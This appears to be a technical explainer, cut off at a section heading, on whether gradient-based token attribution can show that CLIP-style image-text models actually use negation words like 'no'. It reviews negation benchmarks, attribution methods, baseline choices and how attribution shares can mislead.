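# Gradient-based token attribution as a test of whether a vision-language model uses negation words

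## How image-text similarity models work and what using the word "no" would mean

An image-text similarity model takes a picture and a piece of text and returns one number for how well they match. People use these models to search photo collections, to sort images into categories named in words, and as parts of larger systems such as image generators. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. These models are known to handle negation poorly. They often give "a street with no cars" much the same score as "a street with cars", whatever the picture shows. One proposed check is gradient-based token attribution, which uses gradients of the score to work out how much each word contributes to it. If "no" contributes little, the reasoning goes, the model ignores it. Whether that follows depends on how the model computes the score and on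 what "ignores" means.

### From a caption to a score

CLIP is a dual encoder: one network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into a vector of the same length, with neither having access to the other's input. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the text encoder splits the lower-cased caption into tokens, words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152, and adds a start marker before them and an end-of-text marker after them. It converts each token into a vector called a token embedding. A stack of transformer layers (12 in the base size) then updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from other positions. After the last layer, the encoder takes the vector at the end-of-text marker and maps it into the space that texts and images share.

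Each position mixes in information only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "there" and "are" are therefore identical in "there are no dogs" and "there are some dogs". *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) points out that the negation word cannot affect the positions before it. "No" can affect the score only through its own position and the positions after it, ending with the end-of-text marker.

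The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v(I) and the text vector u(T):

s(I, T) = v(I) · u(T) / (‖v(I)‖ ‖u(T)‖)

Since the two encoders run separately, "there are no dogs" has the same vector for every picture. For the model to handle the caption correctly, that vector has to be closer to the vectors of pictures without dogs than to those of pictures with them.

Training does not directly require the model to use the word "no". Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For a batch of N pairs, the model scores every image against every caption, and the loss function pushes up the N scores of true pairs and pushes down the other N² − N. To lower this loss, the model has to tell each caption's image from the others in the batch, and the nouns are usually enough. *When Negation Is a Geometry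 Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a very large batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so treating the caption as an unordered bag of words raises the loss only slightly.

Captions also seldom mention what is missing from a picture. *Know “No” Better*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, found negation words in 0.70% of captions in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train many open versions of CLIP. Many of those negations had nothing to do with the image, such as a line in the caption for a picture of ribs about how the cook will not fail with this technique. The paper also tested CLIP on 40 facial attributes by having it choose between a prompt such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the negated version. Its average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same prompt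 format, the model reached 73.4% on ImageNet, where it has to choose from a thousand categories.

### How well the models handle negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which much recent work uses to measure the problem. It has 18 task variations and about 79,000 examples, built from photographs, videos, chest X-rays and synthetic images. In the retrieval task, the model gets a caption that affirms some things and denies others, and has to find the matching image. In the multiple-choice task, it gets an image and (usually) four captions, each of which affirms an object, denies one, or does both ("This image includes A but not B").

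Negation reduces retrieval accuracy moderately. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, ordinary CLIP models rank the correct image among the top five results about seven percentage points less often when the captions contain negation. The models do much worse on multiple choice. Most of the CLIP models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and larger or newer encoders did no better. On VOC2007, another photograph set, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation.

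Three percent is far below chance because the model fails systematically. Suppose a photograph shows a person and no fork. If "no" has hardly any effect, the false caption "No person is present in this image" scores well, since it names something visible, and the true caption about the missing fork scores badly.

Remedies have improved quickly. The following accuracies come from *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026), which compares models built on the same small size of CLIP. NegCLIP is CLIP trained further on captions with altered word order, and LAION-2B is a public dataset that others have used to retrain CLIP.

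| Model or method | COCO multiple choice | VOC2007 multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, unmodified | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned on NegBench's training data | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| NegCLIP, fine-tuned on the same data | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, unmodified | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| LAION-2B CLIP with Know-Thy-Not | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| LAION-2B CLIP with NAES | 82.4% | 93.0% |

Other fine-tuned models still score well below this. *HANCLIP* (2026), a method that changes the geometry of the embedding space, raised NegCLIP's multiple-choice average from 26.48% to 36.01% and that of LongCLIP, another CLIP variant, from 35.32% to 40.80%. NAES, the method of Pokhrel and colleagues, reaches 84.8% on COCO when the underlying model is Google's newer SigLIP 2. Part of its advantage comes from comparing the four options with one another, and without that comparison the 82.4% drops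 to 74.6%. With six or eight options instead of four, accuracy falls by roughly 9 to 16 points.

The two leading methods leave the encoders frozen. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar parser to find the negated object, scores the image separately for that object, and subtracts a penalty if the object seems to be present. NAES uses a small text model for the parsing and a similar score for the object. Both systems handle "no" well, but they do so outside the text encoder. An attribution on "no" would explain the similarity score s(I, T) for the full caption, which is as bad as before.

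### Three things "uses negation" can mean

The captions "there are some dogs" and "there are no dogs" are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the negation word. In the weakest sense, called sensitivity, a model uses "no" if its score changes when "no" replaces "some". Almost any model passes this test because the two captions have different text vectors. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that CLIP places a sentence and its negation close together but not at the same point, and Sammani and colleagues could distinguish negated from affirmative captions almost perfectly using the text encoder's internal activations.

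In a stronger sense, a model uses "no" if the word changes scores in the right direction. Replacing "some" with "no" in a caption about dogs should lower the score of a picture with dogs and raise the score of a picture without them.

In longer captions, a model must also apply "no" to the right object. "A cat but no dog" and "a dog but no cat" contain the same words but describe opposite pictures. A model handles the first caption correctly if adding a dog to the picture lowers the caption's score and adding a cat does not. NegBench includes a medical example, pneumonia without pleural effusion and pleural effusion without pneumonia, where confusing the two would reverse the diagnosis.

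To measure direction in a way that bears on image search, compare two matched images under one caption. The negation margin of a caption "no X" is the score of an image without X minus the score of a matched image with X:

M = s(I without X, "no X") − s(I with X, "no X")

It is positive when the model ranks the two images correctly. Here is an example with invented scores for two photographs of the same park:

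| | "there are some dogs" | "there are no dogs" | Change from "some" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park with dogs | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Park without dogs | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

The negation margin is 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07, so a search for "there are no dogs" returns the dog picture first. The model is still clearly sensitive to "no", which changes both scores and correctly lowers the dog picture's score slightly more. But the noun "dogs" gives the dog picture a lead of 0.08 under the affirmative caption, and "no" reduces that lead by only 0.01. In general, the margin equals the difference between the two changes, here −0.02 − (−0.03) = 0.01, minus the lead that the affirmative caption gives to the image with the object. The margin is positive only if that difference is larger than the lead.

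### Ranking images and choosing captions

Now suppose that further training adds 0.025 to the score of "there are no dogs" for every image. The park with dogs gets 0.275 and the park without them 0.205. The margin is still −0.07, because both scores rose by the same amount, so the search still returns the park with dogs first. But the caption that scores higher for the empty park changes from "some dogs", which was wrong, to "no dogs" (0.205 against 0.20). The park with dogs still scores higher with "some dogs" (0.28 against 0.275), so both captions are now right. The model would get full marks on a caption test while failing every image search.

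So if "no" changes every image's score by the same amount, it cannot change which image a caption retrieves, but it can change which caption an image selects. A dual encoder can easily produce such a shift. With all vectors scaled to length one, replacing "some" with "no" moves the text vector by d, and the score of image I changes by v(I) · d. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP's image vectors are spread very unevenly across directions, even when considered apart from the text vectors. To the extent that the image vectors share a component, the part of d that lies along it changes every image's score by the same amount.

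CoN-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions built from templates, has benchmark results that look a lot like this. According to Xiao and colleagues, it scores 99.70% on CC-Neg, the caption-choice test made for it, but 25.70% on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice test. Park and colleagues explain that the negated caption in CC-Neg is always the false one, so a model can score well by penalizing all negation words. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gives negated queries lower scores than any query without negation, and retrieves unrelated images for the negated ones. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it moves negated captions toward a single point, regardless of which object is negated.

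Park and colleagues' own benchmark, NegRefCOCOg, reverses the task by giving the model one negated description and two image regions to choose between. A uniform shift does not help with that choice. CoN-CLIP scores 55.45%, slightly below the 57.73% of the CLIP model it started from, and chance is 50%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), a more recent fine-tuned model, also scores much higher on CC-Neg (99.60%) than on NegRefCOCOg (64.55%). The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because NegRefCOCOg descriptions also negate actions and attributes, which may be harder to recognise than missing objects.

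Even image retrieval can overstate how well a model handles negation if few images contain the denied object. Sammani and colleagues had a multimodal language model judge the top image that plain CLIP returned for each NegBench query. It judged that 47.2% of these images fitted the scene and 40.3% both fitted the scene and lacked the denied object, so about 85% of the fitting images met the negation anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore built COCO-Confusion, where every candidate image contains the affirmed object and some also contain the denied one. On its simpler queries, unmodified models score between 61 and 63 in mean average precision, which measures how consistently the right images rank above the wrong ones. Know-Thy-Not reaches 87.1 with its best encoder.

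Kim and colleagues also give a formula for the margin under a simplified model, in which each object has its own direction in the shared space. For two images that differ only in the denied object,

M = −α · β

where α is how strongly the object shows in the image that contains it, and β is how far the caption's vector points along the object's direction. Since α is positive, the sign of the margin depends on β alone. A model that treats "no dogs" like "dogs" has a positive β and ranks the images the wrong way round. Removing the dog component from the caption gives β = 0 and a tie, which Kim and colleagues call dilution. A correct ranking needs a negative β, which they call rejection.

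They also argue that training cannot make β negative. The images paired with "no dogs" captions contain no dogs, so the half of the loss that pulls true pairs together does not push β in either direction. But the other half of the loss pushes captions away from mismatched images, which could well include pictures of dogs. Kim and colleagues reply that "without" occurs in every negated example and any given object in very few, so the model mostly learns a general offset for negation. This reply is plausible and fits CoN-CLIP, but it assumes that a caption's vector is just the sum of its tokens' vectors, which is not true in a transformer.

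Kang and colleagues go further and prove that no embedding space scored by cosine similarity can represent both basic image content and negation. But they define negation strictly, requiring a photograph of a dog to match "no dog" worse than it matches any other text, even "a teapot". A positive negation margin requires only that "no dog" match the picture without the dog better than its counterpart with the dog, and the proof does not rule that out.

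Comparing scores across matched images can show whether a given model does this. Attribution is meant to show it from a single image and caption. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies attribution to chest X-ray models in this way, treating a low value on the negation word as a sign of poor sensitivity to negation and a higher value after fine-tuning as a sign of better understanding. The question is whether the size of that value can distinguish a model in which "no" lowers the scores of the images it should exclude from one in which "no" shifts every score equally or barely shifts any.

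## Computing the attribution of "no" from gradients at the input

A gradient records how fast a function's output changes as each of its inputs changes slightly. Nobody can change a word slightly, so for text the inputs are the token embeddings. For one image and the caption "there are no dogs", the computation goes like this:

1. Split the caption into tokens and look up their embeddings. Here there are six: the start marker, four words and the end-of-text marker.
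2. Run both encoders and compute the similarity score s(I, T).
3. Work backwards from the score through the text encoder, using the chain rule, to get the gradient g_t of the score at each token embedding e_t.
4. Reduce each gradient, a vector as long as the embedding, to one number.
5. Divide by a total over the tokens, if the aim is to compare captions or models.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed an example on a language model, where the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

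The chain rule also shows where the image comes in. Write v̂ and û for the image and text vectors scaled to length one, u for the text vector before scaling, and J_t for the matrix that describes how u moves when e_t moves. Then

g_t = J_tᵀ (v̂ − s û) / ‖u‖

J_t is the same for every picture. The picture affects the attribution only through v̂ − s û, the part of the picture's direction perpendicular to the caption's direction. The attribution of "no" can therefore differ from picture to picture.

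Most of the disagreement between methods starts at step 4. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, gradients give a score for every dimension of an embedding, while users want a score for every word. There are several ways to get from one to the other, and they measure different things. (Some methods also use the model's attention weights. Those come later.)

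### Three numbers from one gradient

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, ‖g_t‖. Its precursor in language processing is the saliency score of Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, who used the absolute value of the derivative in each dimension to measure sensitivity. Liu and colleagues prove that the norm is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a very small step from the embedding can produce. The step may go in any direction, including those in which there are no words.

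Gradient times input is the dot product g_t · e_t. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. A positive value means the score would fall. CLIP adds a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, so the result depends on whether one multiplies the gradient by the embedding alone or by the sum.

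Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the plain gradient a local attribution and the gradient multiplied by the input a global one. Their example is a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger derivative, but if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100.

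The third measure estimates the effect of replacing one word with another. For "no" and "some" it is

g_no · (e_some − e_no)

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find small edits that fool a text classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it in the embedding form given here. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible replacement in the vocabulary.

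Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, "no" is at (1, 0), "some" is at (0, 1), and the gradient at "no" is (0.02, −0.01). The gradient norm is √(0.0004 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.022. Gradient times input is 0.02 × 1 + (−0.01) × 0 = 0.02. The swap vector is (−1, 1), so the swap estimate is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. The first row of this table lists these results, and the other rows list results for different gradients.

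| Gradient at "no" | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Estimated change from "no" to "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.01) | 0.022 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.022 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0, 0.02) | 0.020 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, "no" raises the score by an estimated 0.03 compared with "some", which is correct for an empty park but not for a park with dogs. The second row has the opposite direction but the same gradient norm. In the third row, gradient times input is positive, although the swap would not change the score to first order. In the fourth row, gradient times input is zero, although the swap would raise the score.

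The gradient norm limits the swap estimate, which cannot exceed ‖g_no‖ times the distance between the two embeddings. In the first row, this limit is 0.022 × 1.41, or about 0.032. A norm near zero therefore guarantees a small swap estimate, but when the norm is large, the estimate can be small or large.

All three measures depend on the slope at a single point, and that slope can be close to zero even when the word matters. Li and colleagues found a clear case of this in a simple recurrent network that classified the sentiment of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Almost all the gradient weight fell on the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative and labelled the second clause on its own as positive, so the words with low gradients had decided the outcome.

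### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the gradient is zero even though the input changed the output. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1.

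Their remedy is to choose a baseline input and average the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input. Write E for all the token embeddings of the caption and E′ for those of the baseline. The integrated gradient of token t is

IG_t = (e_t − e′_t) · ∫₀¹ ∇_t s(E′ + α(E − E′)) dα

where ∇_t is the gradient with respect to token t's embedding and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the caption. In practice a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

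The main selling point of integrated gradients is completeness. The attributions of all tokens add up to the score of the caption minus the score of the baseline:

Σ_t IG_t = s(E) − s(E′)

This also provides a check on the computation. If the two sides differ noticeably, the sum needs more points.

If integrated gradients uses the gradient at only one point, the real caption, its formula becomes (e_t − e′_t) · g_t. This is gradient times input when the baseline is zero, and the swap estimate with its sign reversed when the baseline has "some" in place of "no". So both methods can be seen as one-step versions of integrated gradients, but without its guarantee of completeness.

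Tests of which method works best have given mixed results. These tests usually remove the words with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's output drops. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models, got its most reliable attributions from integrated gradients. In Liu and colleagues' tests on six recent language models, however, gradient times input matched or beat integrated gradients in nine of twelve comparisons. But their test removes a word by setting its embedding to zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of that same change. Both results also concern generative models and the ranking of whole sets of words, so they are weak evidence about the attribution of a single "no" in CLIP.

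### When the baseline differs in one word

To isolate the effect of the negation, the natural baseline for "there are no dogs" is its minimal pair, "there are some dogs". Every other token then has the same embedding at both ends of the path, so e_t − e′_t is zero and so is its attribution. By completeness, the whole difference in score goes to the remaining token:

IG_no = s(I, "there are no dogs") − s(I, "there are some dogs")

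This is exact even if the score changes nonlinearly between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point for any input and baseline that differ in one variable. But two forward passes, one for each caption, give the same number without any gradients. In the earlier example of the two parks, the attribution of "no" is the change in score when "no" replaces "some", which is −0.03 for the park with dogs and −0.02 for the park without.

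So there is no reason to compute integrated gradients for this comparison, except perhaps to test the code, and little reason to use the swap estimate unless one wants to screen thousands of replacement words.

The equality requires two captions of the same length. With "there are dogs" as the baseline, "dogs" and the end-of-text marker each move one place to the left, so the captions differ in several positions. Ebrahimi and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted characters, and treated each deletion as a series of replacements.

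The same argument applies to *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), which gives each word its own baseline, the original sentence with that word replaced by a mask token. Enguehard worried that when all words move towards the baseline together, the intermediate points may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning. On BERT, a language model trained to predict masked words, the sequential version beat ordinary integrated gradients on all three sentiment datasets. But by Enguehard's completeness equation, a word's total before normalisation equals the output for the sentence minus the output with that word masked, so masking each word in turn and running the model would have given the same totals.

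### What a baseline of padding, zeros or "some" measures

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" The choice of baseline can change the sign of a negation word's attribution. Suppose that for some image "there are no dogs" scores 0.25, "there are some dogs" scores 0.28, and the caption with a padding token in place of "no" scores 0.22. The contribution of "no" is then −0.03 relative to "some" and +0.03 relative to padding, and both values are correct.

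| Baseline | What the attribution on "no" measures |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors for all words | Its part in the difference between the caption and a text whose word embeddings are all zero |
| Padding for all words | Its part in the difference between the caption and an empty text |
| Padding for "no" only | The effect of having "no" there instead of a filler |
| "some" for "no" only | The effect of having a negation there instead of an affirmation |

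Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero vectors as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, although no text corresponds to these vectors. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) uses padding tokens as the baseline for the caption and a black image for the picture. Its method divides the score among pairs of one word and one image region, and it can account for the full score only if the score is near zero whenever either baseline replaces the real input.

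The baseline's score needs checking because the attributions add up to the difference between the caption's score and the baseline's. If the baseline's score is large, it is misleading to present the attributions as parts of the caption's score. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a language model's output on sequences made up entirely of padding tokens or entirely of mask tokens. For 100-token sequences, the output was 0.07 for masks but 1.12 for padding.

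According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a mask token has a further advantage because a model trained to fill in masked words learns to treat the mask as missing information. Zero vectors and padding have no such meaning for models trained to predict the next word. CLIP has the same problem, since its training does not mask words either. Its training captions normally contain padding only after the end-of-text marker, where it cannot affect the score. A padding token between "are" and "dogs" is therefore unlike anything in the training data, and we cannot assume that the encoder treats it as a blank. The "some" baseline at least starts from an ordinary caption.

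Replacing all the words at once causes a different problem, because the effect of negation depends on other words. In a toy model, the score is 0.20d − 0.10nd, where d goes from 0 to 1 as "dogs" enters the caption and n does the same for "no". With "dogs" present, adding "no" lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.10, an effect of −0.10. When integrated gradients starts from an empty caption, n and d both equal α along the straight path. The derivative with respect to n is then −0.10α, which averages −0.05, so "no" gets −0.05 and "dogs" gets 0.15. The two add up to 0.10, as completeness requires, but "no" gets only half of its effect. The other half goes to "dogs", because "no" changes the score only when "dogs" is present.

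A baseline must also specify the start and end-of-text markers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps its model's special tokens unchanged in the baseline, so their attributions are zero. There is another reason to do this in CLIP, because the encoder takes the caption's vector from the end-of-text marker. If the baseline replaced that marker too, it could receive much of the attribution that would otherwise go to the words.

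### Why gradient times input can sum to zero

Gradient times input does not have completeness, and cosine similarity produces an extreme case of this. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Doubling the length of the final text vector u leaves the score as it was, so the score has no slope along u. That slope is the dot product of the gradient with u itself, and therefore

∇_u s · u = 0

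If a function does not depend on the length of its input vector, its gradient is perpendicular to that vector. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses this result for cosine similarity, whose gradient with respect to an embedding is always perpendicular to that embedding.

For example, let the caption vector be u = (3, 4) and the image vector be (1, 0). The score is 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient at u is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by u entry by entry gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. The sum would also be zero for any other caption or image.

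This matters for anyone who splits the final text vector into parts, for instance by the layer that produced them, and multiplies each part by the gradient. The products show which parts turn the caption towards the image and which turn it away, but they cannot be portions of the 0.6 score. To get portions, one can hold the length of u fixed and divide each part's dot product with the scaled image vector by that length. In the example this gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score.

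Doubling all the token embeddings generally changes the direction of the final vector as well as its length, so the sum at the embeddings is usually not zero. But it need not equal the score either.

### What an attribution share hides

Step 5 usually turns the attributions into shares. If a_t is the attribution of token t, by whatever method, its attribution share is

|a_t| / Σ_k |a_k|

with the sum running over all the tokens that one chooses to count. The table shows what this does to some invented attributions for "there are no dogs".

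| Case | "there" | "are" | "no" | "dogs" | End marker | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.15 | not counted | 0.15 |
| "no" has the opposite sign | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | not counted | 0.15 |
| All values ten times smaller | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.003 | 0.015 | not counted | 0.15 |
| "dogs" counts for more | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.35 | not counted | 0.075 |
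| End marker included | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss of the sign is the most serious for negation, since a "no" that lowers the score of a dog picture and a "no" that raises it get the same share. Ancona and colleagues left one early method out of their comparison because absolute values make it impossible to tell evidence for an output from evidence against it. The third row shows that the share is also the same whether "no" moves the score by 0.003 or by 0.03. In the fourth row, the share halves although the attribution of "no" has not changed. A share may also rise after fine-tuning merely because the other words count for less.

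Shares also shrink as captions get longer. An average token has a share of 0.25 in a caption with four counted tokens and 0.10 in one with ten. Attributions can also be normalised in ways that don't give shares. Enguehard divides each word's attribution by the Euclidean length of the vector of all attributions, which keeps the sign but gives larger numbers than shares. If two words have attributions of 0.03 and 0.04, the first has a share of 0.43 but a value of 0.6 by Enguehard's method.

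Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The chest X-ray study mentioned earlier shows why this is needed. Vu and Sheshappanavar report a "relative attribution" on the negation token of 0.107 for the original model and 0.112 and 0.127 after two kinds of fine-tuning, but they do not give the formula, the baseline or which tokens they counted. If these values are shares of the total attribution, 0.107 is less than half the average token's share in a four-token caption (0.25), but close to the average in a nine-token caption (0.111).

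## Attribution methods built for CLIP and the settings that change their result

All the attributions so far use the gradient at the token embeddings. Several published methods for scoring the words of a CLIP caption work at the text encoder's attention layers instead. Generic Attention Explainability applies to transformers in general, while CLIP4DM and Grad-ECLIP were made for CLIP. All three start from the product of a gradient and an attention weight. They differ in how they treat negative values, which layers they use and how they combine attention heads, and these choices can determine the result for a word like "no".

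### Gradient times attention

A transformer layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. What matters in the end is what they bring to the end-of-text marker, the source of the caption's vector. For each token i, a head computes a value vector v_i from the current vector at that token's position, and an attention weight a_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at the end marker is

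o = Σ_i a_i v_i

Let w be the gradient of the similarity score at o. A small increase in a_i then changes the score at the rate w · v_i, and multiplying this rate by the weight gives

a_i · ∂s/∂a_i = a_i (w · v_i)

This is gradient times input, with the attention weight as the input. It estimates how much the score would fall if the head's attention weight on position i were set to zero and nothing else changed. Suppose a head gives "no" a weight of 0.2, the value vector is (1, −2) and w is (0.03, 0.04). Then w · v is 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05 and the product is −0.01, so the head's attention to "no" lowers the score by about 0.01.

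### Generic Attention Explainability

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, compute this product for every pair of positions in a layer. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂s/∂A)

Here A is the table of all attention weights in one head and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. A relevance table R starts as the identity matrix, meaning that each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates it:

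R ← R + Ā R

After the last layer, the end marker's row of R contains one value per token. The multiplication lets the method include indirect influence. If "dogs" reads from "no" in one layer and the end marker reads from "dogs" in the next, the product of those two entries counts towards the value for "no".

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on models that answer questions about pictures. Their deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens first and tracks the loss of accuracy, so lower accuracy means a better ranking. On 10,000 questions, LXMERT's average accuracy during the removal of text tokens was about 22% with their ranking and 33% with a ranking by raw attention. When they stopped adding up the layers, the average was 42% whether they removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens first, so the ranking no longer separated important tokens from unimportant ones.

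They did not test CLIP, but others have adapted the method to it. The software library Towhee (2022) includes a version that by default reads only the last layer of the text encoder. With a single layer, R is I + Ā, which includes no indirect routes.

### CLIP4DM

Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, wanted to find the word in a caption that does not fit the image. Their method, CLIP4DM, keeps the negative products and treats them as the signal. This rules out multiplying the layers together, since two negative entries would make a positive one. Instead, CLIP4DM takes a plain average:

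r_i = mean over heads and the last three layers of a_i · ∂s/∂a_i

If a word has several tokens, its value is the average of the token values. By default, the method flags any word with a value below −0.00005.

The main evidence comes from FOIL, a dataset in which half the captions have one noun replaced by a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP4DM picks the word with the lowest attribution value as the wrong one. It found the wrong noun 73.2% of the time with ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, and 83.6% with the much larger ViT-H/14. The captions average about eleven words, so random guessing would succeed about 9% of the time. On nocaps-FOIL, which has a wider range of objects, the figures were 60.3% and 71.6%.

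The sign of these values therefore carries information about which nouns fit, but it is less clear that the values measure a word's effect on the score. Nam and colleagues also tried removing each word in turn and picking the one whose removal raised the score most. With ViT-H/14 on nocaps-FOIL, this identified the incorrect noun in the caption 56.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM. Since removing a word directly measures the effect of its removal, CLIP4DM's values must also reflect something else that helps identify incorrect nouns.

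In a negated caption, a word can fail to match the image without making the caption false. For example, "there are no dogs" is true of a picture of an empty park, but "dogs" names something the picture lacks, as a swapped noun in FOIL does. CLIP4DM would probably flag "dogs".

The lowest value does not necessarily mark a word that doesn't match the image, either. In two correct FOIL captions that Nam and colleagues show, the tokens with the lowest values were a full stop and the word "medium".

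### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, give each token the value

H_i = max(0, λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic)

where c runs over the entries (channels) of the vectors. The sum is the same w · v_i as before. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, prove that it equals the gradient at the attention weight, so this part of the method is not new. What is new is λ_i, which replaces the attention weight.

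Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention gives nearly all its weight to a few tokens. They therefore take the similarities from which the attention head computes its weights and rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, calling the results loosened weights. To explain a caption, they add up the values from the last eight of the text encoder's twelve layers.

They chose eight using deletion and insertion tests on COCO captions. An insertion test reverses a deletion test by adding words in order of importance and measuring how fast performance recovers. Both tests ran for five steps of one word each. The table shows average accuracy at finding the right caption for an image.

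| Text layers used, counting from the last | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.235 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.243 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 0.176 | 0.249 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.254 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.028 |

Using eight layers gave the best overall results, but they were only slightly better than with six. In the same tests, Generic Attention Explainability scored 0.208 for deletion and 0.230 for insertion, so Grad-ECLIP ranks the words of ordinary captions somewhat better.

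Cui and Fan raise a more serious objection. To get its values, Grad-ECLIP merges the heads of each layer it reads into a single head without retraining the model, which changes what the model computes. On 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a standard classification test, CLIP's accuracy was 55.9%. Changing the last eight text layers, as Grad-ECLIP requires, reduced it to 31.3%. Changing only the last image layer, as the method does to explain pictures, reduced it to 2.2%. Cui and Fan have a stake in the comparison, since by their own account reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. But the loss of accuracy is large, and it means that the word values describe an altered, less accurate version of CLIP. It is unknown whether "no" has the same role in that version as in the original.

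The loosened weights also cause problems. The token with the lowest similarity gets λ = 0, so its value in that layer is zero whatever its gradient. If that token is "no", the zero results from the rescaling and doesn't measure the word's effect. Cui and Fan also show that the order of the tokens can change, because the method scales the vectors to length one before comparing them. In their example, one token has a similarity of 0.8 and another 1.414. After scaling, these become 0.8 and 0.707, so the token with less attention gets λ = 1 and the other gets λ = 0.

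None of these experiments tests negation words separately. The tests of Generic Attention Explainability and Grad-ECLIP rank all the words of a question or caption, and the datasets for CLIP4DM contain wrong objects, attributes, relations and actions. We therefore have to work out from the formulas how each setting would affect the attribution to "no".

| Version | Negative values | Text layers | Weights |
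|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Set to zero in each head | All | Attention weights |
| Towhee | Set to zero in each head | Last one by default | Attention weights |
| CLIP4DM | Kept | Last three | Attention weights |
| Grad-ECLIP | Set to zero in each layer | Last eight | Loosened weights, single head |

### Removing negative values

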